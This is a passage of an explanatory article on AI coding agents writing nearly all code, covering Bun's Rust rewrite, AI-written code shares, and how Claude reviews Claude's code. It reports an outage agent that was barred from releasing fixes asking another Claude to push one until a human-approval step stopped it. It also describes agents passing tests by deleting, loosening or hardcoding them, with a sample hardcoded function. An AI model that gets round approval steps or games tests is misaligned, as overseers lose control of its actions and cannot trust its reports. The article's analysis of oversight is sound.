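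By Sumner's account, Anthropic has shipped Claude Code with the Rust version of Bun since June 17, before the stable release. Simon Willison confirmed this on his own computer, where he found the names of 563 Rust files inside the program (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026). Prisma, a database company, tested the new version on two problems that had affected its service. In the old version, a leak pushed memory use past 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds of a test. In the new one, memory use stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096 rounds. The other problem, frozen database connections, was also gone.

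By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and he said his team had fixed them all. Several came from code that looks almost identical in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the result. In the Rust version, the compiler removes that type of check from the released program, and the instruction to add the file was removed with it, so the feature worked only in the developers' version. In another case, an agent put in a temporary number that nobody replaced, which reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

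A faithful translation also preserves old faults. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that the main problem was always the quality of Bun's code. He created Zig, so he has a reason to defend it, but Sumner does describe an old counting error that the agents copied into Rust, where it caused crashes.

The agents kept opening pull requests after the merge, and the requests accumulated. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27, an increase of about 67 a day. Piirainen found more than 5,000 open requests across the whole project in August. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude six months earlier, and most now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

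None of these counts measures how many bugs the rewrite caused. Version 1.4 fixed more than 2,900 issues and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October, but these include faults that existed before the rewrite. The growing backlog shows a separate problem, that agents can propose changes much faster than a project accepts them.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR, an outside research group, measures which tasks models can complete by themselves. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that would take a person five hours, though the model itself might finish or fail in 20 minutes.

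In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the model Cherny was using when he reported his December figures. The 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, including the one Sumner used, so these numbers apply only to the start of Cherny's period without handwritten code.

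Three engineers working for a year would put in roughly 6,000 hours, far beyond a five-hour horizon. But the Bun workflows split the job between agents by file, compiler error and failing test. Most of these tasks were small, and the workflows retried failed attempts. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a fault and a test reliably detects failure, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In practice it will be lower, because a model that has misunderstood a problem tends to repeat the mistake. Without a reliable test, the workflow may accept the first wrong answer, so retrying doesn't help.

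Bun was well suited to this because the old program precisely defined the correct behavior and the project had more than a million checks. Gergely concludes that repeating the method requires an equally strong test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the codebase well, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. The tokens for Bun would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

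### What has changed since May

At Ramp, automations now start more sessions of the company's main coding agent, Inspect, than people do. Some sessions start at a set time and others when an outside system reports a problem. Sengottuvelu's comparison counts sessions, some of which only send someone a message, so the automated share of Ramp's finished code could be much smaller. Since about March, another Ramp agent, built on Claude Code, has investigated every incident assigned to the engineers. It proposes a cause and a fix.

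The Claude Code team has taken a similar approach with Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the messaging service Slack. A team can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each and notify the engineer who last changed that part of the code. Wu told Willison in July that an internal version of Claude Tag landed 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests. That figure is a share of pull requests, not of code, and Claude Tag may not have started all of those jobs unprompted, because colleagues also give it tasks directly. She said Claude Code was still the best place for the most complex work, so Claude Tag's share of the difficult changes is probably lower.

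The loops may become simpler. In his talk at Y Combinator the day after Anthropic released Opus 5, Cherny said the new model could work for days, weeks or even months in auto mode. He said users no longer needed /goal, a command that keeps a session working until it meets a condition, because the model continued until it had finished. He mentioned a rewrite in the language Swift that had been running for more than two weeks, with Claude posting progress reports without being asked.

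A loop that tells a model to continue is less necessary when the model keeps going on its own, but recurring jobs still need a schedule. Anthropic has 20 to 30 routines that run every day to delete unused code, add missing tests and combine duplicate code. Its agents produce more unused, untested and duplicate code every day.

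## Does the claim hold for other programmers and other code?

When Cherny calls coding solved, he means that the model can make every change he needs without him typing any code. He doesn't mean that the model's code is always right, or that every programmer can work this way. He complained to Platformer that people take the remark out of context, and said in full that coding is solved "for the kinds of coding that I do". He said he works on pretty simple codebases. The command-line version of Claude Code is fairly new, and the desktop and mobile apps are small.

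He had also named exceptions at AI Ascent a month earlier: big, complex codebases, and unusual programming languages that the model doesn't yet handle well. He usually tells people with either problem to wait for the next model.

### Why TypeScript and React suit the model

Cherny's team chose the tools for Claude Code partly to suit Claude. They used TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that lets programmers state what type of data each part of a program expects, and React, a library for building user interfaces from reusable components. Cherny calls these "on distribution" for the model, meaning that they resemble what was common in its training data. A great many public projects use both, so that data included many examples of the common ways of doing most things. The choice mattered a lot in late 2024, when the models were weaker. Cherny now says the model can write whatever it likes.

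TypeScript also gives an agent quick feedback. The online shop's delivery charge might look like this, with prices in cents:

```
function deliveryCharge(total: number): number {
  return total >= 5000 ? 0 : 500;
}
```

Suppose an agent calls this function with the whole order instead of the order's total. The TypeScript compiler rejects the call, because an order isn't a number, and the agent can correct it in its next step. Plain JavaScript would run the call, the comparison with 5000 would fail every time, and every customer would pay $5 for delivery. The compiler can't catch the error if the agent passes the total in dollars instead of cents, because 50 is still a number. Only a test will show that the customer has wrongly paid for delivery.

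React helps because a component, such as a checkout button, often has its own file that determines how it looks and behaves, so the model can change the button after reading a page or two of code.

### Old, very large and unusual code

An old codebase may have none of these advantages. A bank's core system might have ten million lines, or about 100 million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. A model with a one-million-token context window could hold about 1% of that at a time. The agent has to search for the relevant parts, and it can only search for words it can guess. In the shop example, a search for "delivery" led to the checkout file, and a failed test then led to the second copy of the rule in the invoice file. In a system that programmers have been extending for forty years, the second copy might use the word "freight", be in a program that is written in another programming language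 and runs only at night, and have no test.

The model has fewer examples to draw on when code is in an unusual language. Some companies use languages or libraries they invented, which may be poorly documented and best understood by an engineer who has retired. Tristan Hume, the Anthropic engineer who could use early versions of Claude Code only for narrow tasks, had a similar problem with chips that had no public documentation.

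Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also spoke at AI Ascent, has a rough formula for where models do well. It appears in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which an AI model drafted from the transcript of his talk and which he read before posting. The formula multiplies how easily a computer can check the result, how much attention AI companies gave such tasks in training, how much data exists, and how much the work is worth. Karpathy gives no numbers for these factors, but because he multiplies them, a task that scores very low on one will score low overall. Web interfaces in TypeScript score well on all four. Hume's work was valuable, and it is easy to measure whether a program has become faster, but the model had almost no data on the chips.

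The rewrite of Bun fits this formula better than it fits Cherny's list of exceptions. Bun was a large codebase in Zig, a fairly uncommon language, so the rewrite should have been hard, but Bun's tests and the Rust compiler made the agents' work easy to check. Lichtenberg warns businesses against relying on the example, because Jarred Sumner is an elite developer who knows Bun better than anyone else. A team that inherited its codebase from people who left years ago may have neither the tests nor a developer who knows the code that well.

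Cherny has given two different impressions of NASA, an Anthropic customer. In late May he told Platformer that coding is "not solved yet" for organizations like NASA, which have very big, complicated codebases, and that the model still makes mistakes. On June 8, in Lichtenberg's paraphrase, he said in Aspen that Salesforce, NASA and Y Combinator startups were all trending towards code written entirely by AI. Both statements can be true, since an organization that went from 10% to 30% AI-written code would be moving in that direction but would still have most of the way to go. But anyone who heard only the second statement would get a much more favorable impression of how well AI handles complicated software. Cherny gave no figure for NASA either time.

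Cherny expects the exceptions to become fewer. He compares the present with the early history of the tractor, when a machine that worked for wheat might be no use for corn. It took about 70 years before American farms had more tractors than horses. He thinks AI is going through the same stages much faster.

### What Karpathy and Brockman noticed

Two other speakers at AI Ascent described a change at about the same time as Cherny's. Karpathy had used coding agents for much of 2025 and found them helpful, but often had to edit their work. In December, while on a break, he noticed that code from the latest models "just came out fine". He asked for more, it was still fine, and eventually he couldn't remember when he had last corrected any.

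Karpathy had less of a commercial interest in saying this than Cherny did. He had left OpenAI to start an education company, Eureka Labs, and wasn't selling a coding agent. But he spent that December on side projects, which are usually new and small, like the code Cherny works on. He also describes a mistake that shows why the person still needs to understand the program. An agent was working on MenuGen, his app that adds pictures of the dishes to a photo of a restaurant menu. Users logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payments company. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two could have paid and received nothing. Such code would run without errors and pass any test that used the same address for both. Karpathy concludes that somebody has to know enough to insist on a permanent ID for each user.

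Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that agentic coding tools went from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% over December, according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He was advising startup founders, so he presumably meant programmers in general. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), citing Business Insider, gives 80% as the share of OpenAI's own code that AI writes. It also says that on a podcast in early April, Brockman used the same two numbers for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do. A model that can do 80% of the tasks may write far less than 80% of the code if programmers don't ask it to do them all.

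Brockman's most specific evidence was about one of his systems engineers, who had got no value from any model up to GPT-5.3. The engineer had designed a very complicated optimization that he expected to take his team a week to build. On a whim, he gave the design to the model and went to sleep. By morning the model had built the system, seen that it was slow, measured where the time was going and improved it several times. When Brockman asked whether anyone at the event felt better at writing software than GPT-5.4, some people still did for similar low-level work, specifically writing kernels, which usually means the routines that run directly on AI chips.

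Cherny stopped typing code, Karpathy stopped correcting it, and Brockman estimated a share, but all three accounts place the change between October and December 2025. This suggests that the models improved, and not just that Cherny changed his habits. The accounts aren't completely independent, because Cherny and Karpathy were discussing the subject on X in January. Around the same time, as Nolan reported, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon announced that AI now wrote all of his code too.

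### How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

At AI Ascent, Cherny said that no code anywhere at Anthropic was written by hand. Anthropic's own count, in *When AI builds itself*, puts the share written by AI below 100%. Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, gave a still lower estimate the previous autumn in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

| Date | Source | AI-written share | What it covers |
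|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic's count | Low single digits | Merged code |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| Autumn 2025 | Dario Amodei | 90% | "Many teams" |
| Autumn 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged lines, whole company |
| January 2026 | Company spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Whole company |
| April 2026 | Cherny | 100% | Whole company |
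| May 2026 | Anthropic's count | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| By mid-2026 | Anthropic's leadership | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |

The last two rows are compatible because the leadership's figure includes the many scripts that researchers run once and never merge. If Anthropic merges 1,000 lines in one week, of which Claude wrote 800, and Claude also writes 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, then Claude has written 80% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

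Anthropic's count also understates how much of the merged code Claude wrote. The company's software sometimes fails to recognize Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files that other programs generate. People may therefore have typed much less than the remaining fifth. Cherny's "no manually written code" could still be true, but other passages in the same article make it unlikely. Anthropic predicts there that people will stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and it quotes an employee who mentions having written no code for about five months. Both passages suggest that some people at the company still write code. Probably most now write little or none, and a few still write some.

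Redwood was checking Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

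Redwood relied on Amodei's public statements, private conversations with Anthropic employees and other sources. It concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company-wide average for merged lines was more like 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counted every script that was at all useful. Anthropic drew the same distinction between merged lines and all useful code the following year. Redwood excluded code that models produce during training, which AI companies generate in large quantities and which no employee would otherwise have written.

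The 50% was an informed guess, because Redwood cited no count of the code. Redwood also estimated that the prediction would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's count for May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, was over 80%, and the true share could have been 90% if the unrecognized lines were included. Redwood's timing looks about right, and Amodei's was at least a few months too early even for his own company.

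Redwood advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks about such percentages, and asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure and explain its method. The May count largely meets that request. It is better evidence about the company than anything Cherny has said on stage, because he was giving general impressions of other people's work.

### Startups, large companies and public code

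In January, Cherny predicted that most of the industry would see numbers like his "in the coming months". His own evidence is a show of hands. In late May, he spoke to a couple of hundred people from the newest group of startups at Y Combinator and asked who had 100% of their code written by Claude Code. Half raised their hands. When he asked who used the model for none of their code, one hand went up. He told Platformer that everyone else was somewhere between 50% and 100%, but he can't have learned that from these two questions, because a founder whose code was 10% AI-written would have kept their hand down both times.

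The audience was also unusually favorable. Y Combinator's startups are young and usually small, so almost all their code is new. Some people in the audience may also have been embarrassed to admit in front of their peers and the creator of Claude Code that they still wrote code themselves.

High shares of AI-written code are not limited to startups. Google is a harder test because its codebase is enormous and much of it is old. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of new code there rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in fall 2025 and then to 75%. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, announced the latest figure at the company's Cloud Next conference in April 2026 and said that engineers approve the code.

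Google's 75% is a share of new code, which can be far higher than AI's share of the whole codebase. If a codebase of 100 million lines gains 10 million in a year, and AI writes three quarters of the new lines, it has written about 7% of the total. The 75% also doesn't measure how many of Google's engineers have stopped writing code by hand. If the figure includes completions, a programmer who types the start of every line and accepts the model's suggestion for the rest could produce mostly AI-written code while still typing all day.

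OpenAI's 80% is vaguer. Brockman said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, and The Next Web takes this to mean that AI had some part in 80% of the work, not that it wrote 80% of the lines. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) adds that OpenAI still makes a person responsible for all the code it merges. OpenAI (2026) reports a newer and higher figure: its average engineer now generates 99% of their output tokens with Codex, its coding agent, and the rest with ChatGPT. This figure doesn't count code typed by hand, so someone who typed half a program and had Codex write the other half could still reach 99%.

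Microsoft's figure is too old for a fair comparison. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, put the AI-written share of its code at about 30% in April 2025, a month before the general release of Claude Code. Salesforce had given a similar number by the time Nolan wrote in January 2026, far below the 100% it was reportedly trending towards in June. Snap has more recently reported a share of 65% for new code. Meta set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit.

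By the end of the year, at least one whole company outside the AI labs was working as Cherny does. *Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (Sapunov, 2026), published in November, takes its title from practice at Grigory Sapunov's own company, which works on automated translation. Sapunov has no coding agent to sell, but he has been predicting since 2017 that AI would take over programming, so he may be more inclined than most to believe that it has.

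Public code on GitHub provides evidence that doesn't depend on a company's account of itself. Lenny's Newsletter attributed 4% of public commits to Claude Code in February 2026. That figure covers only one product, and it is probably too low even for that. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as a co-author, but users can turn this off, and a count that relied on the line would miss their commits.

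A study of 30 million commits, published in *Science*, found that AI tools of every kind had together written about 29% of the Python functions that people in the United States put on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code* contrasted this with Cherny's 100%, and argued that independent research differed greatly from a vendor's account of its own use. That was a reasonable point in January, when the study came out. But research takes months to pass peer review, so the commits must mostly or entirely predate the change that Cherny, Karpathy and Brockman describe. The study is now useful mainly as a record of coding before that change.

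According to Anthropic, GitHub commits have since grown from roughly one billion in all of 2025, or about 19 million a week, to 275 million a week in mid-2026. If people were still making 19 million a week without agents, those would be only 7% of the total. The true share could be higher, because some of the increase may come from new users or from automation other than coding agents, or lower, because many people who made commits by hand in 2025 have switched to agents. Agents may also split their work into more, smaller commits than people do, in which case their share of the code would be lower than their share of the commits.

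### What the percentage leaves out

A programmer could have a very weak model write 100% of their code. In 2023, they could have dictated a whole program to a chatbot one line at a time. They would still have done all the programming themselves, probably more slowly than before. Cherny can't be working like this, because nobody can dictate to hundreds of agents at once. But when a company reports a percentage, it doesn't describe how its engineers spend their day, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers are dictating code or delegating the programming to the model.

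AI's share of code can also rise while people type as much as ever. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a month by hand, then has an agent write another 9,000 lines of charts and small internal tools that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, although it hasn't replaced a single handwritten line. Redwood Research raised this problem in its post on Anthropic, noting that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and overdue cleanup that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Some of that work is valuable, but it means that the rise to 80% comes partly from additional code.

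Setting a target makes the number even less reliable. An engineer who needs to raise the AI-written share of their code from 70% to 75% can ask an agent to reorganize a few thousand lines that didn't need it. Casey West, who has agents write most of his code, calls the percentage the most dangerous metric a company could adopt right now, because it is so easy to raise and to believe. *The Code-Generation Percentage Your Org Shouldn't Be Measuring* (West, 2026) compares it to the old practice of judging programmers by lines of code, which led to more lines and worse software. Han-Chung Lee, a machine-learning engineer cited by The Next Web, similarly warns that companies typically produce their internal AI figures to meet adoption targets, and that nobody outside can audit them.

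Even an accurate percentage of AI-written code is hard to interpret when it is close to 100%. A team that goes from 90% to 99% has cut the handwritten share of its code by nine tenths, a much bigger change than nine percentage points may seem. But the remaining 1% may be ten lines that took someone a week to write.

In June 2026, Cherny conceded that the percentage is no longer relevant. A number that is close to 100 for everybody can't show which teams are using AI well. According to the French article *Boris Cherny, le créateur de «Claude Code», l'outil de codage génératif d'Anthropic*, he also admitted that letting AI write 100% of the code was becoming a problem for companies.

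A better test of whether coding is solved is how often a person has to step in. Anthropic tracks this in its employees' Claude Code sessions. A separate Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The hardest category is open-ended problems, such as finding out why a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions. Small changes in this rate mean little, because one Claude model is grading another and the mix of tasks changes over time. But the rate had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, which puts it at about 26% in November 2025, when Cherny had probably just stopped writing code by hand. His own tasks may well have been easier than these. Even so, Claude must still have been making mistakes when he stopped,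 and he had started telling Claude to fix them instead of fixing them himself.

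## Who checks code that no person wrote?

If Cherny worked ten hours on the day he shipped 150 pull requests, he had four minutes for each. With three dozen, which is closer to his usual number, he would have had about 17 minutes for each if he did nothing else. His average pull request in December 2025 added about 154 lines and removed about 147, so to read one that size in four minutes he would have to read 75 lines a minute. The requests on his record day may have been much smaller. But he also spends part of his time talking to users and directing agents, so he can't be reading most of this code closely.

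Cherny's colleagues can't read all of this code for him. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the number of changes added to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At 17 minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 8,500 hours to read, a full day's work for more than a thousand people. Anthropic has therefore given most of the reading to Claude.

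### How Claude reviews Claude's code

In Aspen in June, Cherny said that a team of Claudes with distinct personas reviews each pull request before a person approves it. After the code is merged, scheduled Claude routines tidy it up, and a product called Claude Security scans it for weaknesses an attacker could use.

A persona is largely an instruction about what to look for. In an example from Anthropic's training material, the reviewer must go over every change three times, once for bugs, once for security and once to check that the change matches the written plan. The reviewer can make at most five trivial complaints, so that the serious ones stand out.

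Anthropic began selling its own code review tool in March. The company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that several agents look for bugs in parallel, then try to confirm their findings and discard false alarms. The tool ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them on the pull request. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs the customer $15 to $25, so reviewing three dozen pull requests a day would cost $540 to $900.

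The tool finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. At Anthropic, it caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't include missed bugs or wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

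By October, the Claude Code team had added other checks alongside this reviewer. The table lists the checks Wang described, each with a fault it might catch in the online shop.

| Check | Who or what does it | A fault it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the diff with a fresh context window | A $50 order still pays for delivery |
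| Continuous integration | Servers | The change breaks the invoice |
| Code review | Agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding | A large coupon makes the total negative |
| Security review | Claude, in a separate pass | A customer can open someone else's invoice |
| Risk-based approval | Zero, one or two people, as a classifier decides | The shop now delivers free to other countries, which nobody intended |
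| Merge queue | Servers repeat the checks on the newest shared code | A colleague's change from ten minutes ago conflicts with this one |
| Gradual release | Anthropic's employees, then more and more users | The checkout is slow on old phones |
| Rollback | The author and the engineer on call | Complaints rise, so they restore the old version |

The biggest difference from Cherny's account is that some changes now need no human approval. The team had been moving in this direction for months. In July, Cat Wu told Willison that a responsible engineer still reviewed every change to the core of Claude Code by hand, but that Claude alone reviewed many changes to the "outer layers". The team had dropped human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching every issue there. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on Wang's article, lists billing,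 the automatic updater and the CI settings among the areas that always need a person.

Wang wants most of the team's pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the same person who asked Claude for the change. The tool Anthropic launched in March left approval to people, but customers can now work this way too by using Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, which is in beta, to write a policy that lets Claude approve routine changes. Anthropic suggests first having Claude post its decisions without acting on them, so that the company can compare them with its own reviewers' decisions.

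### What a person's approval can establish

An approval shows that a particular person accepted the change. It doesn't show that they read it, and it is weak evidence that the code is correct. In four minutes, a reviewer can read the description, look at the list of passed checks and skim the riskiest file.

A person can still settle questions whose answers aren't in the code. For example, whether a $55 order with a $10 coupon should get free delivery depends on what the shop wants to offer. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fung, who manages the Claude Code engineers, wants lawyers to judge legal risk, security specialists to read security-sensitive code, and designers to decide whether a feature is good.

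Requiring approval can also stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't, even if the code is fine. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, gives an example from his own work. One of Anthropic's agents investigates outages and may write a fix, but isn't allowed to release it. After an upgrade to a newer model, the agent asked another Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. The attempt failed at a step that required a person's approval. That person only needed to see that the request was improper, not find a bug in the code.

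Human review for ordinary bugs probably gets weaker as the volume of code grows. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of reviewers who were seeing more and more AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer comments, and requests waited more than three times as long. Better code could explain the first two changes, but the longer wait suggests that the reviewers were overloaded. These numbers are weak evidence, because Buenahora doesn't name the study and works for a company with an interest in the subject.

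Reviewers also know less about the surrounding code than they used to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody keeps the whole codebase in their head. Nobody does that for a large handwritten program either, but someone once understood each part well enough to write it. When one agent writes a file and other agents review it, the first person to study it may be someone trying to fix it during an outage.

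Clinton says that Anthropic records the reasons for each automated approval and that people later review a sample, weighted towards the riskier changes. A new AI reviewer can only post comments at first, and his team tries to get malicious changes past it before letting it do more.

### "Pretty much every bug" and one third

Cherny has repeatedly described the automated reviewer as nearly perfect. In March he wrote that it finds "99%+ of the bugs" before an engineer does a sanity check, in a post reproduced in gu-log's *Claude Code Catches 99%+ of Bugs, Engineers Just Sanity-Check* (2026). In Aspen he said that "we catch pretty much every bug", as quoted in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026). Anthropic published a much lower number at about the same time. It examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that automated review of every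 change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs.

Both could be true, because they describe different sets of bugs. Suppose programmers put 1,000 bugs into a product. Human reviewers and tests catch 970, and the other 30 reach users and cause incidents. Later, an automated reviewer checks the same changes and finds 960 of the bugs that were caught and 10 of the 30 that were missed. It has found 97% of all the bugs, but only a third of the ones that caused incidents. Those bugs are harder to find on average, because each had already got past the human reviewers and tests.

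The one-third finding is still the better evidence, because Anthropic had a list of known bugs and could see which ones the reviewer found. No such list exists for Cherny's percentage, since nobody can count the bugs that the reviewer and everyone else have missed so far. The incidents are also the failures that a company most wants to prevent, and the reviewer would have missed about two thirds of them.

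A newer model would probably do better on the same list. The team also turns the pull requests behind each incident into test cases for the reviewer, and Wu says later versions must not do worse on them. That should raise the reviewer's score on past incidents, but part of the improvement may come from tuning it on those same cases.

The team's results since June are encouraging. Wang reports that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled by September, while the share that the team reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40%. If the team used to revert 20 of every 1,000 merged requests, it would now revert about 24 of every 2,000, so the number of reverts may have stayed about the same while output doubled. But the revert rate only reflects bugs that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. It leaves out bugs that the team fixed with another pull request, and splitting work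 into smaller requests would lower the rate by itself.

Other companies have reported similar results. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, according to Clinton. It doubled its releases while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Anthropic's *Office Hours with Boris Cherny* mentions an engineer at the payments company Stripe who merged 600 AI-written pull requests in six months and had to revert one. Anthropic published both examples on its website, and it is unlikely to feature a customer whose results got worse.

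### Is the code any good?

Code can work and still be hard for the next engineer to understand. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. Cherny stopped writing code by hand in about November 2025, when, if these colleagues are right, Claude's code was on average somewhat worse than what Anthropic's engineers wrote themselves.

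These are the opinions of people who build and use the product, and Anthropic doesn't describe any comparison in which engineers rated code without knowing who wrote it. The people giving these opinions may also have become less demanding, since a programmer who no longer edits a file by hand has less reason to care if it is awkward to edit.

Anthropic's session success rate, which is based on another Claude's judgments, has a different weakness because users only correct mistakes they notice. If Claude had fixed the delivery charge at the shop's checkout but left $5 on the invoice, and the user had thanked it and closed the session, the judge would probably have recorded a success. The 76% success rate on the hardest tasks in May 2026 may therefore include sessions that produced bugs nobody had found.

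### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Every reviewer Wang describes is a Claude, which matters if different Claudes make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a certain bug a fifth of the time, and five reviewers make their mistakes independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times, but if they all miss the same bugs, five reviewers are no better than one.

Clinton says that Anthropic's narrowly focused reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". paddo tested models on past changes from a real codebase and found that each one tended to repeat the same failures. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Giving each Claude a narrower job helps catch bugs that a busy reviewer would overlook, but it helps much less with bugs that Claude doesn't recognize even when looking directly at them.

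paddo also has other companies' models review code after Claude has. In 51 such reviews in September and October, they found at least one real bug 45 times and a serious one 29 times. One bug counted a refund twice after the payments company Stripe took too long to respond, and another could have let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, and Claude threw those out.

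These reviews are good evidence that a model from another company finds bugs that Claude has missed, and running one costs little. They don't show that Claude misses serious bugs in more than half of all changes, because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Programmers had also added new code between some of the reviews, and paddo ran Claude at medium effort.

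More review can also do harm. Imbue (2026) had Claude's reviewer look at 15 tasks that an agent had already solved correctly. The reviewer raised issues in eight, and in six of those the issue was a request for more tests. Another agent then addressed the comments, and in one task it changed more than the reviewer had asked for and broke working code. One case in 15 is too few to give a reliable rate, but a reviewer that always has another suggestion gives agents many chances to break working code. One pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to think again.

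### Claude Code's own record

The clearest evidence of what gets past these checks comes from faults in Claude Code itself. In spring 2026, users complained that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

On March 4, the team reduced the default amount of thinking the model did, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users said it seemed less intelligent, and the team reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, the team added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the team removed the instruction after four days.

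The other change, made on March 26, had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session record so the model can see why it made each edit. To save time and money, the team decided to delete old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the new code deleted it again at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of its own reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The team fixed the bug on April 10.

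That change had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Most tests don't leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it, so the bug rarely had a chance to appear. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from the team, which took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic then gave the faulty pull requests to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the related codebases, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is a reason for confidence in newer reviewers, as Anthropic says, but the test covered only one bug, and the person running it knew there was a bug to find.

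Users helped expose the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic hasn't confirmed everything in her analysis, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults the company found. Many of its staff had been using versions of the program that differed from the public one, which made it easier to miss what customers were seeing.

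On July 1, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited 60 seconds after asking the user a question and could then continue without an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, complains that this removed a safeguard without proper notice. The feature worked as intended, so a reviewer checking the code for bugs might have found none. Like the reduced thinking time in March, the change was a decision about how the product should behave, and Anthropic reserves such decisions for people.

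Anthropic's *Changelog* lists many smaller faults. One correction in version 2.1.251 stops Claude Code from silently overwriting the record of an earlier session. Another closes a gap between checking permission and opening a file. During that gap, someone could have swapped in a link and made Claude Code read or change a file outside the folder the user had approved. Code written by hand has bugs like these too, and the list doesn't show who wrote the faulty lines, so readers can't tell from it whether Claude makes more of them.

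### Why passing the tests is weak proof

An agent whose job is to make the tests pass can do so without fixing the program. It can delete the failing test, loosen it, or write code that recognizes the test. Suppose the online shop has decided that an order must still come to $50 after any coupon to get free delivery, and someone writes a test with a $55 order and a $10 coupon. An agent could pass it like this, with prices in cents:

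```
function deliveryCharge(total: number, coupon: number): number {
  if (total === 5500 && coupon === 1000) return 500;
  return total >= 5000 ? 0 : 500;
}
```

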